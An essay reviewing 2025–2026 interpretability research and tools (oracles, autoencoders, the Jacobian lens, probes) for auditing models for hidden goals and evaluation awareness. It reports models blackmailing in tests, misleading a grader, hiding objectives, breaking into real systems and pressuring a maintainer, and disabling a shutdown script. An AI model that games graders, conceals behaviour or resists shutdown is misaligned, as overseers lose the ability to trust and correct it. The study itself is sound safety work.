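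Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a word without ever saying it, in a version of the game Taboo. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The best black-box method had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat it on two of the three tasks.

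An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything about the model's computation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text. The Taboo test is less open to this objection because the secret word is not in the text.

Oracles also produce made-up answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some with a simple recipe and asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks. It answered that users had chosen a certain brand name to be memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. Such errors are hard to spot because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like. Rewording a question could also shift these oracles' scores by 10%.

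### Natural language autoencoders

The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic does without questions. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error

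L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to h.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text that led to each activation. The descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60–80% after the main training.

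The two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Confabulation is the more serious problem. An NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions were right more often about themes than about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that they could measure these error rates only for claims about the text, which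 a reader can check. Claims about the model's reasoning may be just as wrong, but readers have nothing to check them against.

The researchers recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it, which is good evidence for the explanation and doesn't depend on the accuracy of any one description.

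They also returned to the model from the auditing game, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. With an NLA, the investigator could identify the hidden objective without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not help. When the investigator could search only the first stage of the training data, it found the Oxford documents so easily that it hardly needed the NLA.

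This is the best result so far for a tool of this kind, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of an NLA from a later layer did not mention reward models at all. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the older rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones.

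### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, takes a more mathematical approach. Its method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ. The change carries through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and all later ones. For small changes, a matrix of derivatives describes the effect. The researchers average this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts:

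J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They multiply an activation by J_ℓ, rescale the result and apply the model's usual unembedding step. This gives a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency from the use of a concept in one context. In a hypothetical example, moving along a direction raises the score of "fake" by 3, 1 and 2 in three contexts, so the lens records the average, 2. But if it raises the score by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, the effects cancel and the lens records 0. The lens could therefore miss a concept whose effect depends heavily on context.

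To test the lens, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared prominently in the lens's list just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 such categories, swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The paper calls these directions collectively the J-space. Its more surprising claim is that the model also reasons with them, although they account for no more than 10% of the variance in its activations.

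The paper also repeats the Sonnet 4.5 experiment in more detail. The researchers chose about 27 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", that the lens had shown on six versions of the blackmail test. They removed the corresponding directions and ran each version 30 times. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%.

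If the runs were independent, seeing no blackmail in 180 of them would put the original rate below about 1.7%, so the increase is unlikely to be chance, although six prompts is a small sample. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, writing that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. The experiment doesn't show how many of the removed directions are specific to tests, since the concept "fake" can also apply to emails outside a test.

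In the model from the auditing game, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of answers to all kinds of prompts, including simple arithmetic. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. The comparison is clean, but the researchers already knew which two words to count. An auditor would have to notice them in long lists of mostly words such as "chat" and "assistant".

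Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words like "secretly" and "trick". Many of these words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practised any. These words may therefore reflect the content of a model's training documents as well as what the model is disposed to do.

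The paper also says that the basic lens covers only single-token concepts and that well-practised misbehaviour might not pass through the J-space. A list without suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bad intentions.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the important reasoning appears there. Anthropic's audits found several cases where some of it was apparently missing. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a programming task, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Nothing in the model's output explained the line, but NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

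Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a simpler case of this kind by intervention. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Since the edit concerned only the reward, the result suggests that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. The test used one artificial prompt, on which the model's behaviour was brittle.

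Words about deception can also have an innocent explanation. In another test, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported a simpler explanation, that the model worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer. When researchers applied the Jacobian lens to a similar case, the word "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, probably because the system prompt had described tool calls as private.

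The largest study of unwritten reasoning concerns evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of these ten, the model had never written that it was in a test. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

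Nobody can directly check what the model represented about its situation, so they changed things that should affect that representation. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though some differences were small enough that they could be noise.

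These results are better evidence of differences between groups of transcripts than of absolute rates. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so a false mention in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The comparison group is also small, so its result of two in 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. In the blackmail test, the method missed awareness that the model had written down, because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentence.

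Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability tools mainly on questions with no known answer. Most of the examples come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. To find out how reliable the tools are, researchers have to test them on questions they can also answer another way.

### Comparisons with ordinary questioning

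Sheshadri and colleagues made such a comparison with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It learned the behaviour either from documents that described it or from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers also trained the versions not to confess. Half were trained only on examples of not confessing, and the other half were also penalised for confessing.

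The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and it succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right. It could always converse with the model under investigation, and with conversation alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Each other condition added one tool. The best tools were black-box ones in which another AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Success rose to 58.0% with a tool that had the investigated model continue pieces of raw text, and to 53.2% with one that had it write the user's side of a conversation.

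The five white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect, compared with conversation alone, depended on how the model had been trained:

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Good examples only | +0.9 |
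| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancelled. Steering models towards honesty was especially harmful because it made them report faults they did not have and sent the agent after false leads.

Still, the comparison doesn't show that looking inside a model is useless. The black-box tools gave no benefit either until a second AI model ran them, so much of the difference between the two kinds of tools came from the second model's help, while most of the white-box tools read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts. White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

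All of these behaviours were planted, which may have made the white-box tools look better than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had evidently misled the model, because it made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

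The researchers collected many such experiments, then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In one condition, the model was given only the original transcript. In the others, it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models studied. The result was the same when Claude, GPT and Gemini models made the predictions, and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools. Several of the researchers had helped to develop NLAs, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result.

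The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated that the feature caused it in only 0.6% of cases. A planted secret is easier to find than a natural cause because it often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas a natural cause is usually already visible in the prompt.

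Karvonen and colleagues did not compare the tools with a full black-box audit, in which the investigator could have run the edits and seen the answers. They ruled that out because it would have made prediction unnecessary. They found that when a behaviour had a clear cause in the prompt, reading activations added nothing to reading the transcript. This result counts against using the same tools to explain harder cases, such as evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the transcript, but the study didn't test those cases directly. They also excluded steering and patching, the white-box methods best suited to causal questions.

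They raise a related doubt about using NLAs to suggest hypotheses. In all four of the published case studies they examined, including the Russian replies, Claude Opus could guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. An easily produced list of guesses may therefore provide some of the same benefit, although someone still has to find out which guess is right.

*Pando* (2026) suggests that white-box methods are most likely to help when a model's explanations of its decisions are missing or false. It tested models that explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gave every method the same number of questions. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or false, the paper singles out gradient-based attribution as helpful. This method calculates how sensitive an answer is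 to small changes in the input or the activations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that the benefit depends on which flaw auditors are looking for. In medical models with planted biases, all three white-box tools helped auditors find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

White-box methods may be most useful against a model that successfully conceals its behaviour. A 2025 auditing game gives some support to this idea, since investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. AuditBench gives evidence against it, because white-box tools did worst on the models trained most strongly not to confess. The question remains open, and the answer may depend on how the model came to conceal its behaviour.

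### Probes as monitors

An NLA takes too much compute to run on every conversation, because a model as large as the original writes up to several hundred tokens about each activation. A linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation.

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models. Its researchers reported in January 2026 that existing probes trained on short inputs did not work well on long ones. New designs fixed this, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes in the inputs. Combining the probes with a language model that read the conversation gave good accuracy with little compute.

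The company's earlier probe for harmful requests had scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, which disguised the requests in new ways. Both findings can be true, because a probe can handle new disguises but fail on a much longer conversation. Developers therefore need to test a monitor on each kind of change they expect in use.

Even a score of 0.999 leaves many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, about ten harmless ones will rank above each harmful one on average. A company can manage that if a second monitor examines the flagged conversations, but not if it blocks every flagged conversation automatically.

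### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic had to explain misbehaviour by Claude models in its cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which the models reached the open internet, TechSpot reported. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

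After disclosing a fourth incident, Anthropic published an assessment in September. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to staff and further transcripts for METR's own investigation.

A transcript shows what evidence a model had and what it wrote about that evidence, but it may not show whether the model represented the target as real when it broke in. If the model accepted the false description, it made a mistake about its situation. Carrying on while representing the target as real is a more serious fault. Activations could help distinguish these cases, but because NLA measures of evaluation awareness are only relative, investigators would need to compare the incidents with similar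 runs in a sealed simulation. Even a clear representation of the target as real would not show that this representation influenced the decision.

Replays can test that influence without access to the model's internals. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes replays in which telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

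The replays are stronger evidence than a description of activations would be, because they changed a possible cause and measured the behaviour. They make it less likely that the model attacked only because nobody had told it that the target was real. They don't show whether the model believed the new prompt, which a measurement of its internal state could help show.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity with Sonnet 4.5. One way to investigate it here would be to suppress the models' evaluation awareness during the replays.

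## Rival research programmes, December 2025 to December 2026

After poor results with sparse autoencoders, researchers had no method that most of them trusted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped complete reverse-engineering as its goal and turned to safety problems it could work on immediately. Other researchers kept the goal but looked for better units of explanation. Some trained new transformers that were easier to interpret, some split up a model's weights, and some returned to the individual neurons that most of the field had abandoned by 2023.

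### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

The DeepMind team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, after being disappointed with what ambitious work, including its own, had achieved. The reconstruction error of learned dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing. When an experimenter disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, which makes causal experiments hard to interpret. Current models also work as agents over many steps, sampling text and calling tools, so their behaviour involves far more than one pass through the network.

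Models had also become more interesting to study. Earlier ones did not recognise tests or cheat on their tasks in ways worth investigating, so researchers could prepare for such problems only in theory. By 2025 they could examine real cases, or plant a problem in a model and see whether anyone could find it. The team thought interpretability's useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, which suggested that complete understanding wasn't necessary.

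Its projects now start from a way to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, go well. The researchers then choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal concerning future models, and a proxy task on a current model. For example, developers will need to know how well future models behave, but they can't learn this from tests if the models act differently when tested. The North Star is to prevent that difference in behaviour, and the proxy task is to suppress evaluation awareness in a model that already has it.

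A proxy task is worth using only if success would convince researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. Even a good proxy task can fail if people optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any deception the model doesn't announce.

These tasks can test understanding as well as control. If refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, which researchers can check. The team wants such checks to avoid relying on interpretability's own concepts. It considers a latent's causal effects and test-related label weak evidence. It finds it more convincing if the model blackmails more often when a vector made from test-related prompts is added to its activations.

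In one project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang trained models on data in which every example contained a misleading cue. They wanted to stop the models from learning the cue without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they found that removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training worked. This also helped prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

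### Simple methods and a shutdown script

The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and developing new ones only when those fail. Its leading example is the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, where the best way to suppress evaluation awareness was a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although they had appealed to researchers partly because they might find cleaner directions for abstract concepts.

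The team used the same approach to investigate why models resist being shut down. A model solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal learned that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. In what looks like self-preservation, it sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even when its instructions said "please let us shut you down".

The researchers first read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while deciding. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the researchers told it in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations.

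This is good evidence about Gemini, because the behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed the suspected cause. It doesn't settle the matter for other models, because according to the essay, Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the clarification. The method also depended on the model writing down the conflict that caused its behaviour, so researchers would have less to read if a model reasoned without writing.

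### Objections to the pragmatic programme

Critics replied that people rarely know in advance what an important discovery will be good for. Newton could not have explained how mechanics would change the world before he developed it, and he might never have done so if he had only considered projects likely to be useful within ten years. On this view, a field that chooses its problems by foreseeable impact will make many small improvements and miss the theory that would have mattered more.

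The team accepted that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, but they want some of the field to continue with it. They think the next researcher to choose a project is already too likely to prefer curiosity-driven work. They recommend limiting exploration in advance, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of what it finds. They said they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI go well.

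The DeepMind team's own leading example gives its critics some support. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They weren't trying to raise the measured rate of misbehaviour, which would have been a bad target because damaging the model could also raise it. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group is likely to stumble on something important because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, neither of which most researchers have.

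The other main objection is that focusing on metrics comes at the expense of understanding. A 2026 essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, distinguishes between judging research by what it teaches about how a model works and judging it by how much it improves a measured outcome. The pragmatic programme compares work on a model's internals with black-box methods, which take less effort. The essay argues that the projects that survive will therefore be those that beat black-box methods, whether or not they improve understanding. It also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the description may include reasoning that never took place.

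This is too harsh on natural language autoencoders, which helped an investigator identify a planted objective without the training data. Comparing resource-intensive methods with those that need fewer resources is fair if the aim is to make a particular model safer, but it can mislead when research needs several years to become useful. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes in 2025, but that result is weak evidence of how the next method for decomposing a model would do after the same amount of work.

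### Gao's case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025, giving his own opinion rather than his team's. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each one yields a little information, and the programmer builds up a confusing and possibly wrong picture of the program. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were false. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either well-behaved or scheming.

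His other reason is that future AI will probably differ from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that people who rely on them are hoping the methods last long enough.

One commenter on his essay added that a complete account might let developers fix the cause of a problem, whereas training a model to reduce a warning signal rewards it for hiding the signal. A complete account might also be harder for a model to evade, but nobody has shown this.

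The DeepMind team had complained that researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability couldn't tell whether they were making progress. Gao thinks they can, and proposes two demanding tests. In the test for features, a researcher writes an explanation of when each feature is active, calculates the activations it predicts, and substitutes them for the real ones in the model. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before.

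Researchers test circuits with causal scrubbing. Suppose the proposed explanation is that a neuron registers only whether a word is in French. The researchers replace its activation on one French word with its activation on another, which should make no difference, and make the equivalent swap for every other part of the explanation at the same time. Any loss of performance means the network was using something the explanation left out.

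Gao admits that on the strongest tests researchers can think of, all existing methods score exactly zero. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, and wants researchers to get results on weaker tests and then move to stronger ones. He thinks incentives are an obstacle, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look less impressive than an earlier one that met a looser standard. His solution is for the field to value rigour more.

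When every method scores zero, however, researchers can't tell which of two methods is better, so in practice they have to rely on the weaker tests for feedback. Reconstruction error and sparsity were also weaker tests, and researchers spent two years improving their results on them. Gao's tests have the advantage of measuring whether an explanation can replace the computation it explains, but they still need evidence that improving on a weak version brings a method closer to scoring above zero on a strong one.

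### Transformers with few connections

Gao's main evidence is his team's work on weight-sparse transformers, which OpenAI published in November 2025. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron has a weight for every number in the residual stream. If a concept is spread over many neurons, any later part of the model that needs it can read from all of them. The OpenAI researchers allowed each part only a few connections, which made spread-out concepts harder to read and pushed the model towards keeping each concept in one place.

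Researchers trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept nearly all of the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left. They then chose simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each one, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

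For example, a Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one. In the sparse model, one neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark. A person can check each step from the weights.

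Gao compares such results with the indirect-object circuit of 2022, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The test is also slightly stricter, because it replaces the rest of the model with averages taken over all the training text, not just over sentences like the test prompts.

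The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the OpenAI researchers built models to be interpretable, while the 2022 team had to explain an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that his methods could be extended to existing models. One idea is to train "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one, perhaps for a narrow range of inputs.

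The larger problem is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. The OpenAI researchers also had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. No company will deploy a model like that in place of its best one. Even within the sparse models, Gao writes, a randomly chosen neuron is usually much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team isolated. He hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Such a version might contain recurring patterns that would make the next model easier to study.

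### Whether a person could hold the detail

Another commenter asked what Gao meant by full understanding. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it seems impossible, because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than a human mind could hold.

A defender could require only that the person be able to answer any given question after enough time, looking up parts of the model as needed. But to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which again requires going through all the detail. The defender could then give up certainty and ask only for answers much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter had become less hopeful about this because networks compensate for damage and contain parts that work against each other. If ambitious researchers will accept answers that are only more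 reliable, it isn't clear how their goal differs from the pragmatic one.

I think that last step goes too far.

Researchers who aim to replace a model's computation with an explanation will choose different experiments from those who aim to fix a particular behaviour, even if both groups expect to fall short. But the objection does count against any plan to prove that a model contains no hidden goal, since that claim covers every part of the model. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, mainly because it might provide new tools and its results may carry over better to very different AI systems.

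### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the ambitious goal and works on ordinary networks. It tries to divide up a network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activations those weights produce. In 2025, Sharkey hoped parameter decomposition would start a third wave of research.

The method writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

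Each component c measures how far its input points along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. Researchers want the components to be faithful, minimal and simple. Components are faithful if they add up to the original weights, minimal if the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and simple if each does as little as possible, which here means reading one direction and writing one.

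Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published a first version in January 2025. It estimated which components mattered for an input, ran the network with only those, and penalised any change in the output. Each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method expensive, and the results depended heavily on the settings. In June, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a cheaper version, stochastic parameter decomposition, which trains as follows:

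1. Start with random components and penalise any difference between their sum and the original weights.
2. For each input, have small helper networks estimate the importance g_c of every component, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each component by m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Run the network with these altered components and penalise any change in its output.
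5. Penalise the total importance, so that the helpers call a component important only when they have to.

A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, so the output stays the same only if the component doesn't matter for that input.

In the pentagon from the toy models, for example, the first step, h = Wx, compresses five features into two numbers. W can be split into five components, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, then h = m₁W₁, where m₁ is the strength of component 1 and W₁ is the first column of W. The other four components multiply zeros, so their strengths don't affect h, and the penalty pushes their importance to 0. If the helper gave component 1 an importance of 0.5, its strength would vary between 0.5 and 1, and h would be a quarter too short on average.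 Training therefore raises this importance to 1.

Another way is to split W into its two rows, one for each number in h. The rows also add up to W, and each is just as simple as a column. But feature 2 points in the direction (0.31, 0.95), so it needs both rows, as do features 3, 4 and 5. When one feature is active, the network needs 1.8 rows on average, but only one column. The importance penalty therefore favours the columns, which are the features' true directions. The researchers recovered these directions in experiments on such toy models, even though five features shared two dimensions.

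By 2026 Goodfire had moved from toy networks to a language model, using a later version of its method called VPD. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that VPD found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs performed many more separate computations than they have neurons, one might expect more components than neurons. The count is only suggestive, because VPD penalises the use of components and could miss rare ones.

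Nobody has shown that the components are the parts a network uses. The penalties determine what counts as a good decomposition, as the sparsity penalty did for autoencoders, and that penalty turned out to favour latents that miss some of the cases they should cover. Researchers also have to decide which of these very simple components belong to the same mechanism. They can check the result in a toy network whose features are known. They can't do this for a language model, so they need to predict what removing a component will do on inputs not used in the decomposition.

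### Cammarata's return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original circuits research and is now at Goodfire, argued that most of this machinery was unnecessary. He claimed that a network's neurons are already its meaningful parts, and that researchers had misread the evidence that convinced them otherwise.

Cammarata and Olah had assumed that in the 2020 car circuit, later neurons would recover the car signal from the dog neurons it seemed to spread across. Cammarata now reports that nothing recovers it. He never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of no published one with the right structure.

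He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but added improvements developed since then to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He concluded that the original's later layers were messy because of faults in its architecture, and that weak tools had made them look worse.

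This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, because a shortage of neurons can't explain a mess that disappears without adding neurons. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks packed in unrelated concepts to save space, their neurons should have been harder to interpret. Instead, the small networks represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into several more specific ones.

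He proposes recursive generalisation as an explanation for neurons that still seem to have several meanings. In this process, a neuron starts with one function and develops others from it as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated, but its training history shows how they are connected.

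Cammarata's figures for language models are more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used older models, weaker tools and different criteria, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

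He warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. It also depends on counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. The simplest form of superposition in the toy models stores two unrelated features in opposite directions along one dimension, and a neuron that did this would count as two clean poles. The figure therefore can't by itself rule out superposition, though it would still help anyone trying to read the model, because positive and negative activity are easy to separate.

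Even if recursive generalisation explains why the "diy" neuron responds to both the letters and the phrase, a monitor that uses the neuron will also respond to both. An auditor would still need to know which meaning applies to a given input.

### What neurons write, and how many a model needs

Some of the best support for Cammarata comes from looking at a neuron's output instead of its input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely answer. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics, and an automatic description based on when it activates doesn't mention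 the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, its meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers, which makes it easier to follow a computation through the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. They interpreted outputs with the Jacobian lens, which expresses them as words, so their method may miss an effect that no single word describes.

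Linsefors offers a way to reconcile these findings with the older theory. She expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition is more useful in the stream because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has about 459,000 MLP neurons writing to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Superposition would be less useful in the neurons, and she argues that if features overlapped there as well, the interference would create too much noise. If she is right, neurons are good units for studying MLPs, but anyone reading the residual stream still has to separate overlapping directions.

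Even if each neuron has one function, a model may use too many neurons for anyone to follow. In November 2026 Curt Tigges, a colleague of Cammarata's, and coauthors tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

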